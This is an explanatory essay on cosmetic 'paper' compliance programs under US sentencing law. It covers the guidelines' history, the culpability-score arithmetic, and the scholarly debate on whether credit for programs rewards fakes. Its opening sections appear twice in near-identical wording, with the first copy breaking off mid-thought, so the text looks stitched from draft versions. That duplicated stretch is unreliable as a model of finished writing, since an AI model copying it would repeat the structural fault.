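# Cosmetic corporate compliance programs and how to test whether a program works

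## What compliance programs are and why US law rewards them

A compliance program is a company's system for preventing and detecting lawbreaking by its own people. It usually includes a written code of conduct, training, a hotline for reporting suspicions, audits, and discipline for people who break the rules. A bank runs one to catch money laundering, for example, and a drug company runs one to stop its sales staff from paying doctors to prescribe its drugs.

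US law gives companies credit, meaning some legal benefit, for having these programs. Since November 1991, the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines, the chapter of the federal sentencing manual that covers convicted companies and other organizations, have offered a lower fine to a company that had an effective program when the crime happened. Prosecutors and civil courts offer other benefits.

Credit also gives companies a reason to fake compliance programs. Whoever grants the credit must judge a program largely by its visible parts, and a company can produce most of those (the code, the course, the hotline number) without changing how anyone behaves. A cosmetic program, which prosecutors call a "paper program," has the visible parts but does not reduce misconduct, and management never seriously meant it to.

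### Why a company answers for an employee's crime

Under US federal law, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee or other agent commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee need not be senior, and a company policy against the conduct is generally no defense. Federal courts borrowed this doctrine, called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), from the civil law of injuries. The Supreme Court accepted it in a criminal case in 1909, when it upheld the New York Central railroad's conviction over illegal rebates on sugar shipments. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's current guidelines text, *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), describes organizations as generally "vicariously liable" for their agents' offenses.

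The doctrine is broad, and a company with 50,000 employees cannot stop every one of them from breaking the law, whatever it spends. If courts ignored a company's efforts to prevent crime, those efforts would earn it nothing once a crime had occurred. They could even hurt the company, since an internal audit that uncovers a crime also produces evidence against it. The federal system therefore rewards a good program with a lighter punishment rather than treating it as a full defense, so the company is still guilty but pays less.

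### How the guidelines came to include programs

Congress created the Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch, in the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. It mainly worried that judges were giving very different sentences to similar individuals. It was less concerned about companies, though Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, quote a Senate report's complaint that white-collar offenders could write off small fines "as a cost of doing business."

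Jackson and Grilli's *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* reports that no witness at the US Sentencing Commission's first hearing on organizations, in June 1986, suggested lighter punishment for companies that already had compliance programs. Witnesses mentioned programs only as something a judge might require of a convicted company as a condition of probation. The Commission's draft of October 1986 offered two ways to set fines, one based on the company's culpability and ability to pay, and the other on the harm done and how hard the crime was to detect. Both allowed leniency for a company that disciplined the culprits afterward, but neither mentioned a program already in place. The Commission then postponed its work on organizations to finish the guidelines for individuals.

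The idea came up in hearings held after the Commission released a staff paper in July 1988. The paper treated penalties as a way to shape companies' incentives to comply. A working group of private defense attorneys made a similar argument in May 1989. That November the Commission published a draft that offered lower fines for compliance efforts. A second draft, published a year later, defined an effective program by the company's "due diligence" in preventing and detecting crime. The commissioners adopted the final version unanimously, and it took effect on November 1, 1991. Jackson and Grilli call the philosophy behind it "carrot and stick."

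The witness list helps explain the result. According to Grilli and colleagues, the National Association of Manufacturers, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and general counsels of private businesses testified about what makes a program successful, alongside academics and federal agencies. Companies that might claim the credit therefore helped define what earns it. Their involvement doesn't make the definition bad, since they also knew the most about running programs.

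The Commission revised the definition in April 2004. It had convened a 15-member advisory group in February 2002, and five months later Congress responded to the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and ordering a review of the organizational guidelines. The advisory group concluded that the guidelines had succeeded in getting companies to develop programs but gave too little guidance on what makes one effective. The Commission moved the criteria out of the commentary and into a separate guideline, §8B2.1. It also spelled out the board's duty of oversight, required training at every level of the company, and added that a company must promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct and a commitment to obeying the law. An outsider can check oversight and training against board minutes and attendance records, but no comparable document exists for culture.

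### The seven requirements

Section 8B2.1 lists seven things a company must do at a minimum. The left-hand column below puts them in plain words. The other two columns separate what an outsider can readily see from what usually stays inside the company, a distinction that is not in the guideline.

| Requirement | Visible from outside | Mostly hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Set standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime | The code of conduct | Whether staff follow it when a sale depends on breaking it |
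| 2. Have a board that understands and oversees the program, a senior executive responsible for it, and a day-to-day manager with resources, authority and access to the board | Job titles, committee charters | Whether that manager can stop a deal, and what the board does with the reports |
| 3. Try to keep people with a known history of illegal conduct out of positions of authority | A background-check policy | Which offenders the company promoted anyway |
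| 4. Train the board, executives, employees and, where appropriate, outside agents | Course materials, completion rates | What people do differently afterward |
| 5. Monitor and audit, evaluate the program periodically, and offer a way to report crime without fear of retaliation | The hotline number, the audit schedule | What the audits skip, and what happens to people who call |
| 6. Back the program with incentives and discipline, applied consistently | The disciplinary policy | Whether the best salesperson gets the same treatment as a clerk |
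| 7. After finding a crime, respond appropriately and fix the program | Announced reforms, public settlements | Offenses the company found and buried |

Some outsiders can see more than others. An investor sees little beyond the middle column. A prosecutor with a subpoena can read the emails, and a monitor (an outside person installed under a settlement to check on a program) can interview staff. But none of them sees everything in the right-hand column, and some of it isn't written down anywhere in the company.

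The company must also assess its risks periodically and adjust all seven items to them. For instance, a firm whose salespeople can set prices needs procedures to prevent price-fixing. Small firms can meet the standard informally. They can train employees at staff meetings instead of in courses, and a manager can walk around and check employees' work instead of relying on an audit department.

What strikes me as most important is easy to miss in the list.

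## What compliance programs are and why US law rewards them

A compliance program is a company's system for preventing and detecting lawbreaking by its own people. It usually includes a written code of conduct, training, a hotline for reporting suspicions, audits, and discipline for people who break the rules. For example, a bank runs one to catch money laundering, and a drug company to stop its sales staff from paying doctors to prescribe its products.

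US law rewards companies for having these programs. Since November 1991, the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines, the chapter of the federal sentencing manual that covers convicted companies and other organizations, have allowed lower fines for companies that had an effective program when the crime happened. Prosecutors and civil courts offer other benefits. All of these benefits are called credit.

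Credit also gives companies a reason to fake a compliance program. The officials who grant it have to judge a program largely by its visible parts, and a company can produce most of those (the code of conduct, the training course, the hotline number) without changing how anyone behaves. A cosmetic program, which prosecutors call a "paper program," has the visible parts but does not reduce misconduct, and management never seriously meant it to work.

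### Why a company answers for an employee's crime

A company can commit a crime only through people acting on its behalf. Under a doctrine called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), which federal courts borrowed from civil injury law, a company is guilty if an employee or other agent commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a criminal case in 1909, when it upheld the New York Central railroad's conviction over illegal rebates on sugar shipments. The employee need not be senior, and a company policy against the conduct is generally no defense. *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), the current text of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's guidelines, describes organizations as generally "vicariously liable" for their agents' offenses, meaning legally responsible for what someone else did.

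The doctrine is very broad, and a company with 50,000 employees cannot stop every one of them from breaking the law, whatever it spends. If courts punished a company that tried hard to prevent crime the same way as one that ignored it, the effort would bring no legal benefit once a crime had occurred. It could even hurt the company, since an internal audit that uncovers a crime also produces evidence against it. The federal system therefore rewards a good program with a reduced punishment rather than treating it as a full defense, so the company is still guilty but pays less.

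### How the guidelines came to include programs

Congress created the Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch, in the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. It was mainly worried that judges were giving very different sentences to similar individuals. It was less concerned about companies, though *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) quotes a Senate report's complaint that white-collar offenders could write off small fines "as a cost of doing business."

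Jackson and Grilli found in *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* that no witness at the Sentencing Commission's first hearing on organizations, in June 1986, suggested treating an existing compliance program as a reason for lighter punishment. Witnesses mentioned programs only as a condition of probation that a judge might impose on a convicted company. The Commission's draft of October 1986 proposed two ways to set fines, one based on the company's culpability and ability to pay, the other on the harm done and how hard the crime was to detect. Both allowed leniency for a company that disciplined the culprits, but neither mentioned existing compliance programs. The Commission then set organizations aside to finish the guidelines for individuals.

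The idea came up in hearings after July 1988, when the Commission released a staff paper that treated penalties as a way to shape companies' incentives to comply. A working group of private defense attorneys made a similar argument in May 1989. That November the Commission published a draft that included fine reductions for compliance efforts. Another draft a year later defined an effective program by the company's "due diligence" in preventing and detecting crime. The commissioners adopted the final version unanimously, and it took effect on November 1, 1991.

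The witness list helps explain the result. According to Grilli and colleagues, those who testified about what makes a program successful included the National Association of Manufacturers, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the general counsels of private businesses, alongside academics and federal agencies. Companies that might later claim the credit therefore helped define what earns it. They also knew the most about running programs, so their involvement doesn't make the definition a bad one.

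The Commission revised the definition in 2004. It had convened a 15-member advisory group in February 2002. Five months later, Congress reacted to the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and ordering a review of the organizational guidelines. The advisory group concluded that the guidelines had led companies to develop programs but gave too little detail on what makes one effective. In April 2004 the Commission moved the criteria from the commentary into a separate guideline, §8B2.1. It spelled out the board's duty of oversight, made training mandatory at the top of the company as well as the bottom, and added that a company must promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct and a commitment to obeying the law. Board minutes and attendance records give an outsider some evidence of oversight and training, but no comparable document exists for culture.

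### The seven requirements

The left-hand column below puts in plain words the seven things Section 8B2.1 says a company must do at a minimum. The other columns separate what an outsider can readily see from what usually stays inside the company, a distinction that is not in the guideline.

| Requirement | Visible from outside | Mostly hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Set standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime | The code of conduct | Whether staff follow it when a sale depends on breaking it |
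| 2. Have a board that understands and oversees the program, a senior executive responsible for it, and a day-to-day manager with resources, authority and access to the board | Job titles, committee charters | Whether that manager can stop a deal, and what the board does with the reports |
| 3. Try to keep people with a known history of illegal conduct out of positions of authority | A background-check policy | Which offenders the company promoted anyway |
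| 4. Train the board, executives, employees and, where appropriate, outside agents | Course materials, completion rates | What people do differently afterward |
| 5. Monitor and audit, evaluate the program periodically, and offer a way to report crime without fear of retaliation | The hotline number, the audit schedule | What the audits skip, and what happens to people who call |
| 6. Back the program with consistent incentives and discipline | The disciplinary policy | Whether the best salesperson gets the same treatment as a clerk |
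| 7. After finding a crime, respond appropriately and fix the program | Announced reforms, public settlements | Offenses the company found and buried |

Some outsiders can see more of a company than others. An investor sees little beyond the middle column, while a prosecutor with a subpoena can read the company's emails.

The company must also assess its risks periodically and adjust all seven items to them. For instance, a firm whose salespeople can set prices needs procedures against price-fixing. Small firms can meet the standard informally, by using staff meetings instead of training courses and having a manager walk around to observe the work instead of maintaining an audit department.

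None of the seven requirements specifies how much crime a program must prevent. The program has to be "generally effective," and the company has to evaluate whether it is, but the guideline gives no method for doing so. In practice, most of a company's documentation can consist of activity measures, which count what a program does, such as the share of staff trained. The requirements don't include an outcome measure, such as the rate of violations or the share of planted problems that the program catches. The closest the guideline comes is a note in the commentary that repeated, similar misconduct casts doubt on whether the company took reasonable steps.

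### What a program takes off the fine

A judge starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure set by a table according to the seriousness of the offense, the company's gain from the offense, and the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

The judge then calculates a culpability score, a points total that scales the base fine up or down. Every company starts at 5. The score rises by up to 5 points if managers took part in the crime or tolerated it (more for larger companies), by up to 2 for a history of similar misconduct, by up to 2 for violating a court order or probation, and by 3 for obstructing justice. An effective program takes off 3. A company that accepts responsibility gets 1 point off, 2 if it also cooperates fully, or 5 if it does both and reported the offense promptly, before an investigation or exposure was imminent.

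The score determines a minimum and a maximum multiplier, and the judge normally picks a fine between the two results. For scores from 1 to 10 the manual's table reduces to a simple rule:

- lowest fine = 0.2 × score × base fine
- highest fine = 0.4 × score × base fine

A score of 0 or less gives minimum and maximum multipliers of 0.05 and 0.20, and any score above 10 counts as 10. With a base fine of $10 million, the fine ranges are as follows.

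| Company | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No program, no other adjustments | 5 | 1.00–2.00 | $10–20 million |
| Effective program | 2 | 0.40–0.80 | $4–8 million |
| Effective program, full cooperation, accepts responsibility | 0 | 0.05–0.20 | $0.5–2 million |
| No program, but reports itself, cooperates and accepts responsibility | 0 | 0.05–0.20 | $0.5–2 million |
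| No program, 5,000 or more employees, a top executive took part | 10 | 2.00–4.00 | $20–40 million |

A compliance program is therefore worth a 60% discount to a company with nothing else on its record. A company that reports itself reaches a score of zero even without a program. Subtracting three more points would not change its fine range, though the judge may consider a score below zero when choosing a fine within that range. A program is still useful to that company because it must discover the crime before reporting it, and programs are partly meant to detect crimes.

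The formula does not cover some crimes, including environmental ones, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* shows that judges applied it to only 36 of the 110 organizations sentenced in fiscal 2025. The dollar figures in the offense table change from time to time, and the Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) revises them for inflation, effective November 1, 2026.

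A company that meets all seven requirements still loses the reduction if it learned of the offense and unreasonably delayed telling the authorities, although it may take a reasonable time to investigate first. It also loses the reduction if a senior manager took part in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it. "Senior" here covers the top management of the whole company, the heads of any unit with 200 or more employees where the offense occurred, and the people responsible for the program. If the person involved had substantial authority but ranked lower, or if the company has fewer than 200 employees, the judge instead presumes that the program was ineffective, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

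A company keeps its reduction despite managers' involvement in the offense if the people who run the program day to day report directly to the board or a board committee, the program detected the offense before outsiders did or were likely to, the company reported it promptly, and nobody running the program was involved. The detection condition is the closest the formula comes to a performance test, because it requires the program to have caught the offense.

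### Credit before sentencing, and outside criminal law

Over thirty years, judges gave the sentencing reduction for compliance programs to just 11 of the 4,946 organizations they sentenced, according to Grilli and colleagues, so that reduction can hardly be the main incentive to have a program. Most of the reward now comes earlier, when prosecutors decide whether to charge the company.

The best result for a company that could face charges is a declination, a prosecutor's decision not to charge it. The next best is a non-prosecution agreement, in which the company makes promises and prosecutors file no charges. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but drop them later if the company keeps its promises, which often include improving its compliance program. A good program can also spare the company a monitor, an outsider who checks, under the settlement, whether the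 company is building its program and whether the program works. Avoiding conviction matters because a convicted company may lose government contracts or licenses worth far more to it than the fine.

The sentencing reduction applies only to a program that existed when the crime occurred. But under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors consider the program both at that time and when they decide whether to bring charges, so a company can earn credit for a program it built after getting caught. Such a program has had little time to prevent anything, so prosecutors have to judge it mostly on its design and the company's promises.

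Employment law also rewards compliance programs. In two 1998 cases, Faragher v. City of Boca Raton and Burlington Industries v. Ellerth, the Supreme Court gave employers a defense against some claims that a supervisor had harassed an employee. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the employer's procedures. Employers cannot use the defense if the harassment led to a firing, demotion or similar official act. They usually show reasonable care with an anti-harassment policy and a complaint procedure.

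In corporate law, compliance programs benefit directors personally. In the 1996 Caremark case, a Delaware court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings legal problems to their attention. Shareholders can sue directors who fail to do so, but the standard is hard for shareholders to meet. A board with a working reporting system is usually safe from liability even if the system missed the misconduct.

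### Cosmetic programs and what they resemble

Three hypothetical medical device makers each have 400 salespeople, a code of conduct, a hotline and a training completion rate of 98%. At each company, the authorities catch one salesperson bribing a hospital's purchasing manager.

Alder has a cosmetic compliance program. The company bought its code of conduct from a law firm and its training from a vendor. Its compliance manager has no budget for audits, and the sales director has told her to leave the ten largest accounts alone. Bribes are as common as they were before the program.

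*Birch*'s chief executive is frightened of bribery and spends heavily on lectures about the law. But the salespeople already knew that bribery was illegal, and the bribe money moves through independent distributors, which nobody at Birch has thought to audit. Bribes are as common as before here too. Birch's program is ineffective, but it is sincere because management meant it to work.

*Cedar* audits its distributors, withholds commission on suspicious sales and has fired two regional managers. Bribes have fallen from about four a year to about one. The salesperson the authorities caught had used his own cash, which left no trace in the accounts. Cedar has a good program that failed once, and §8B2.1 states that failing to prevent or detect the offense does not necessarily mean that the program is not generally effective.

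A single bribe is weak evidence that a company's compliance program is ineffective. Suppose bribes occur independently, and that a company with an ineffective program averages four a year while one with an effective program averages one. The first company has at least one bribe in about 98% of years, and the second in about 63%. Learning that a bribe occurred in a given year therefore raises the odds that the program is ineffective by a factor of only about 1.6 (0.98/0.63).

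Telling Birch from Cedar requires an estimate of how many bribes are paid, including the ones nobody caught. Telling Alder from Birch requires evidence of intent, which is found in budgets, emails and instructions like the sales director's. But motive alone does not make a program cosmetic. If a company cares only about the fine discount and builds a program that cuts bribery to get it, it has done what the Commission hoped for in 1991.

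Birch is hard to classify under the guidelines. Its program isn't generally effective, so on a strict reading it earns no credit. But most of the seven requirements call for reasonable steps, and Birch can document many such steps.

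## The theory: when a cosmetic program pays

Alder's cosmetic program prevents no bribery, but an official who sees only the device maker's code of conduct and training records might still reward the company. Legal scholars have argued since the 1990s about how often this happens and whether companies would behave better if the law gave no credit for compliance programs. Most of them assume that a company weighs the cost of a program against the fines it expects to pay, so simple arithmetic is enough to check much of the argument.

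### Krawiec's case against credit

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argued that credit rewards imitation. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. A company can easily copy the visible signs of an effective program.
2. Courts and regulators struggle to tell whether a program really works, especially when they examine it after a violation.
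3. They therefore give credit to copies as well as to real programs.
4. A company that profits from breaking the law can copy a good program, collect the credit and carry on as before.

Companies can easily copy the parts of a compliance program, partly because the guidelines list them and outside firms sell many of them. Laufer observed in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (1999) that vendors sold compliance products much as brokers sell commercial insurance.

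Judging a program after a violation is hard because every program that reaches a criminal court has failed at least once, and the bribes it prevented leave no record. The company's own numbers are often ambiguous. Laufer noted that a rise in calls to an ethics hotline could mean that employees trust the hotline more, that misconduct has increased, or both. He concluded that there was no accepted way to measure how well a program works in a large public company.

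A court that cannot tell real compliance programs from cosmetic ones could refuse credit to both. Sentencing judges have come close to that, since they almost never give the reduction. Krawiec herself counted only two reductions between 1994 and 2001. Her argument therefore depends on prosecutors, regulators and civil courts, which give most of the credit.

A company also needs a motive to adopt a cosmetic program, and Krawiec suggests two. Breaking the law may be profitable for the company, because fines are too low or the authorities catch too few offenders. Or it may hurt the company but benefit its managers, who collect this year's bonus and may have left by the time the shareholders pay the fine. A cosmetic program can also reassure customers and investors, who might otherwise punish the company themselves.

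Krawiec predicted two harms. First, the law would deter too little misconduct, because companies that keep breaking it would face lighter penalties. Second, companies would waste money on compliance. The law treats a company without the standard structures harshly, so even one whose managers already take the law seriously has to buy them in case an employee commits a crime. To indicate the scale of spending, she cites an estimate that US companies were spending $200 million to $300 million a year on diversity training, with mixed results.

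She also concedes, as many critics of corporate programs do not, that most managers are no doubt genuinely committed to preventing violations. This makes the waste look worse, because most of the companies buying unnecessary structures are then honest. It reduces the loss of deterrence less than it seems to, because the companies that get into trouble are not a random sample. Suppose 80 companies in 100 have sincere programs that work and 20 have cosmetic ones, and that a company with a cosmetic program commits four times as many violations as a company with a working one. The two groups then commit the same number of violations. If the authorities catch the same share of each, half of the cases they see involve a cosmetic program, even though only a fifth of companies have one.

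### Who decides what "effective" means

Krawiec compares law to an incomplete contract. The people who wrote the guidelines could not specify what makes a program effective in every company, so others have to fill the gaps when companies build their programs and when courts judge them. In her account, the people with the most at stake fill most of these gaps, including executives and division managers, human resources staff, in-house lawyers, and the outside lawyers and consultants who sell compliance services. A training vendor, for instance, gains if courts accept training as proof of care, whether or not the training changes anything.

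Her history of the guidelines supports this. In the mid-1980s a whistleblower disclosed fraud, overbilling and kickbacks among defense contractors. Fifty-five contractors agreed to adopt ethics codes, training and hotlines, largely to keep federal regulators away. Representatives of their group, the Defense Industry Initiative, later testified before the Sentencing Commission. The guidelines that followed, which some people in the compliance business nicknamed "The Ethics Consultants Full Employment Act of 1991," closely resemble the contractors' own terms.

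Contractors trying to avoid regulation might still have found measures that work, and the history of the rule can't show whether they did. Krawiec relied on statistical studies for that part of her case, and she did not claim that every form of cooperation between government and business must fail. She was less cautious about giving credit for compliance programs, arguing in a separate article, *Organizational Misconduct*, that any system of liability based on internal programs is likely to fail because courts and agencies know too little about whether the programs work.

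### Why courts may not look

Sociologists had described a similar gap between appearance and practice without assuming that anyone was cheating. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt many formal structures, useful or not, because the people they depend on expect to see them. A school or hospital without the expected offices and procedures looks negligent and may lose money and support. When the structures get in the way of daily work, the organization keeps them on paper, lets its staff work differently, and avoids close inspection that would expose the difference. Meyer and Rowan called this separation of policy from practice "decoupling".

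Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley, applied the idea to employment discrimination and extended it to the courts. In her theory, which she called legal endogeneity, courts get their idea of compliance from the organizations that the law is supposed to control. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes the process. The civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination but said little about how an employer should prevent it. Employers responded with antidiscrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which showed that they were paying attention to the law. These structures spread until they seemed normal. Employers' lawyers told clients that the structures would protect them from lawsuits, then made the same argument to judges. Many judges had led or represented large organizations, and they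 came to accept the structures as evidence of fair treatment, although none of the statutes explicitly required them.

In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested this account, and the 2015 article used the same data. The researchers sampled 1,024 federal civil rights opinions issued from 1965 through 1999 by taking roughly every fiftieth case from a legal database. Law students read each opinion and recorded what the judge did with any of 45 kinds of structure. The researchers counted it as deference when a judge used a structure as evidence that there was no discrimination without examining whether the structure was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was not.

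Two of their cases show how far courts can defer to a company's procedures. In Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital (1984), a man claimed that the hospital had fired him because of his race. The appeals court counted it against him that he had not used the grievance procedure, even though the personnel director had told him it would be "useless." In Leopold v. Baccarat (2000), an employee complained of harassment by her supervisor. Under the company's policy, she was supposed to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing. The policy also did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects and still ruled for the company.

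Other judges did examine how a company's rules worked in practice. In McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light (1986), a company said that it had denied a woman a promotion because of its rule against hiring relatives. The court found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and that the promotion would not have broken the rule anyway. Across the sample, the average opinion contained 0.40 structures that the judge deferred to and 0.42 that the judge examined, so judges skipped the examination about half the time.

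Edelman and colleagues found that deference grew over the period, as the structures became more common. Judges also deferred more in cases where they had to infer an employer's intent than in harassment cases, where the Supreme Court had made policies and complaint procedures legally relevant. Krieger and colleagues found that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred, especially before liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees. This link is hard to interpret because a judge who has already decided for the employer may mention the policy only to justify the result. The researchers also worked from the opinions alone, so they could not check whether a structure that a judge examined and approved worked.

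How much a better test could achieve depends on whether Krawiec's or Edelman's explanation is right. In Krawiec's version, courts want to know whether a program works but cannot find out, so better evidence should help them. The judge in Leopold had the evidence and gave credit anyway, so a better test would not have changed the result unless the law had required the judge to use it. Edelman's theory also leaves open which structures work. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on her 2016 book *Working Law*, leaves the question of when symbolic structures might be effective to future research.

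### A program as insurance

Protection against a loss makes people less careful to avoid it, an effect economists call moral hazard. A driver who is fully insured against theft, for example, has less reason to lock the car. Laufer argued that companies buy compliance programs for much the same reason they buy insurance, and that the programs can also make companies less careful.

Laufer argues that a program protects the company by making a crime look like the act of one disobedient employee. The company can point to the policy that the employee broke and help prosecutors build a case against that person. It has no financial reason to spend more on the program than this protection requires, but if it spends less, it ends up paying for crimes that the authorities attribute to it. Laufer expects that once the company has spent the minimum, top management will have less reason to worry about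 crime lower down, and some managers may even encourage it.

He calls this the "winking" of top management. For instance, a sales director might set targets that nobody can meet legally, while the company's code of conduct forbids bribery. Laufer admits that deliberate signals are hard to tell from accidental ones, since top managers in a large and complex company may really have lost track of what their subordinates do. The distinction matters because, under the guidelines, a company generally loses its reduction if a senior manager was involved, but keeps it if the manager winks without leaving a record.

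Laufer acknowledges that the comparison with insurance has limits. No insurer takes over the company's loss or spreads it among many customers, and he likens a program to a fire extinguisher that a homeowner buys. Insurers control moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the customer. The guidelines do something similar, since a company that earns the full reduction for its program still pays 40% of the fine. His argument is strongest where credit removes the penalty, as a declination does, and weakest where executives expect to be prosecuted themselves.

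The company Laufer describes might build its program in good faith and relax only afterward. Inspectors could then find a genuine program in the first year and a cosmetic one five years later.

### The case for credit

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, explain why abolishing credit and fining every guilty company in full could make things worse, even if credit attracts cosmetic programs.

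They distinguish preventive measures from policing measures. Preventive measures make a crime harder to commit or less rewarding, without changing the chance that the authorities catch the company. Examples include tighter security at a drug warehouse and bonuses tied to long-run profits. Policing measures, such as recording brokers' phone calls, investigating suspicions and reporting crimes, raise the chance that the company is caught.

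For prevention, Arlen and Kraakman usually prefer strict liability, under which a company pays for its employees' crimes however hard it tried to stop them. The company knows its business best, and if each crime costs it enough, it will find the cheapest way to prevent crimes without a court judging its methods. Policing is different because it also produces evidence against the company. Prosecutors can subpoena a company's records, and the company has no right to withhold them on the ground that they incriminate it. The government built allegations against Princeton Newport, a securities firm, partly from the firm's trading records and tapes of its traders' calls.

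Arlen and Kraakman illustrate the problem using the example of a company that must either monitor its employees properly or not monitor them at all. The fine for each violation is *F*, and the cost of monitoring is *M*.

- Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect each violation with a probability of 1/5. Expected fines are 5 × 1/5 × *F* = *F*.
- With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2. Expected fines are 3 × 1/2 × *F* = 1.5*F*, and the company also pays *M*.

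Monitoring prevents two of the five violations but leaves the company worse off, because its expected fines rise from *F* to 1.5*F*. Raising the fine doesn't help, because it widens that gap. Even when monitoring does pay, the company may gain too little from it. Suppose instead that monitoring cuts violations from five to two and raises the probability of detection to 1/3. Society avoids three violations, but the company saves only a third of one fine.

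Credit can fix this. If a company that monitors gets the guidelines' 60% reduction, its expected fines fall from 1.5*F* to 0.6*F*, and monitoring is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.4*F*. Credit may also make employees take monitoring seriously. A broker often can't tell whether the recorder is running or whether anyone will listen to the tape. Under strict liability, he may guess that the company would rather not know what is on it. If the company must monitor to earn the reduction, he has more reason to believe that somebody is listening.

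Arlen and Kraakman's numbers also illustrate Krawiec's concern. Suppose another company gets the same 60% reduction for a cosmetic program that detects nothing. It still has five violations and a 1/5 chance of detection for each, so its expected fines are 0.4*F*, less than the 0.6*F* that the honest company pays, and its program costs less to run. The reduction therefore makes real monitoring cheaper than doing nothing, but a cosmetic program is cheaper still. To make real monitoring the cheapest option, courts would have to deny the reduction to more than a third of cosmetic programs, and to a larger share after accounting for the extra cost of real monitoring.

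Arlen and Kraakman accept that credit works only if courts can judge what a company should have done. They expect courts to assess equipment better than effort, because a judge can more easily confirm that a company installed a tape recorder than that somebody listened carefully to the tapes. They still favor a legal duty to monitor, arguing that even a poorly defined one will produce some monitoring, while strict liability may produce none. Krawiec would reply that a poorly defined duty produces programs that only look like monitoring.

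Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts. Krawiec must assume that cosmetic programs cost much less than real ones, that officials seldom expose them, and that enough companies or managers profit from violations to want them. Arlen and Kraakman must assume that officials can recognize real monitoring reasonably often, and that the evidence a company collects about itself has a good chance of reaching the government. Each of these assumptions can hold in one industry and fail in another. Krawiec lists Arlen and Kraakman as supporters of the guidelines' reduction, but they too criticized the guidelines, because they thought the incentives to monitor, investigate and report were inadequate.

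### A worked example

In this invented example, employees' violations earn a company $5 million a year in illegal profit. The authorities have a 10% chance of catching the company, which then pays $20 million, or $8 million if it gets credit for having a compliance program. A cosmetic program costs $0.5 million a year and always earns the credit. A real program costs $3 million a year and stops the violations, so the company also gives up the $5 million.

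| Choice | Expected fine | Program cost | Lost illegal profit | Total yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No program | $2.0 million | $0 | $0 | $2.0 million |
| Cosmetic program | $0.8 million | $0.5 million | $0 | $1.3 million |
| Real program | $0 | $3.0 million | $5.0 million | $8.0 million |

A cosmetic program costs the company $0.5 million and cuts its expected fines by $1.2 million, leaving it $0.7 million better off than with no program. The example also shows Laufer's moral hazard. Stopping the violations would save the company $2 million a year in expected fines if it had no credit for a program, but only $0.8 million with credit.

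Now suppose that inspectors test the program whenever the authorities catch the company, and that they expose a share *x* of fakes. A company whose fake they expose pays the full $20 million. In millions of dollars, faking then costs

0.10 × [8(1 − *x*) + 20*x*] + 0.5 = 1.3 + 1.2*x*

This exceeds the $2 million cost of having no program once *x* passes about 58%. Courts could lower that threshold by punishing companies with fake programs more heavily than companies without a program. For example, if a company paid $32 million when inspectors exposed its fake program, the threshold would fall to about 29%.

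But once better testing removes the reward for faking, the company's cheapest choice is to cancel the cosmetic program and keep breaking the law, because a real program costs $8 million and having none costs $2 million. The testing saves the company the price of a useless program without preventing any violations. Even if inspectors exposed every fake, a real program would pay only when the expected fine exceeded $8 million, which with a $20 million fine means a detection chance above 40%.

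Detection and testing also affect each other. The next table gives the cheapest choice for different combinations, with the original fines.

| Chance of getting caught | No fakes exposed | 60% of fakes exposed | All fakes exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Cosmetic program | No program | No program |
| 25% | Cosmetic program | Cosmetic program | No program |
| 50% | Cosmetic program | Real program | Real program |

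When companies are more likely to be caught, credit for having a compliance program is worth more, and so is a convincing fake. So if inspectors expose 60% of fakes, a company with a 25% chance of being caught still fakes a program, while one with a 10% chance no longer does. If inspectors expose no fakes, a real program becomes the cheapest choice only when the chance of being caught exceeds about 94%.

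The example favors the real program by assuming that it stops every violation. The monitoring Arlen and Kraakman describe left three out of five violations and made them easier to detect, so a company with a program like that needs credit to come out ahead. But the example also ignores benefits of honesty unrelated to fines, such as keeping customers who would leave after a scandal. It also leaves out managers who obey the law because they think they should.

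Raising the fine can also make a real program pay, and the design Arlen and Kraakman proposed would make that depend less on inspectors. A company that had done everything required of it would face a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, and any other company would face a larger fine. If the violations in the example do $12 million of harm, the fine with credit would be $120 million instead of $8 million. A company whose fake program went unexposed would then still expect to lose $12.5 million a year, compared with $8 million for a company with a real program. Inspectors would still have to check for monitoring that exposes crimes without preventing them, because a company gains from such monitoring only if it gets a lower fine for it.

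A company may be unable to pay fines that large, and prosecutors may not want to impose them. Laufer found that prosecutors in the 1990s already deferred to large companies and often settled for civil penalties because a criminal case might hurt many innocent people.

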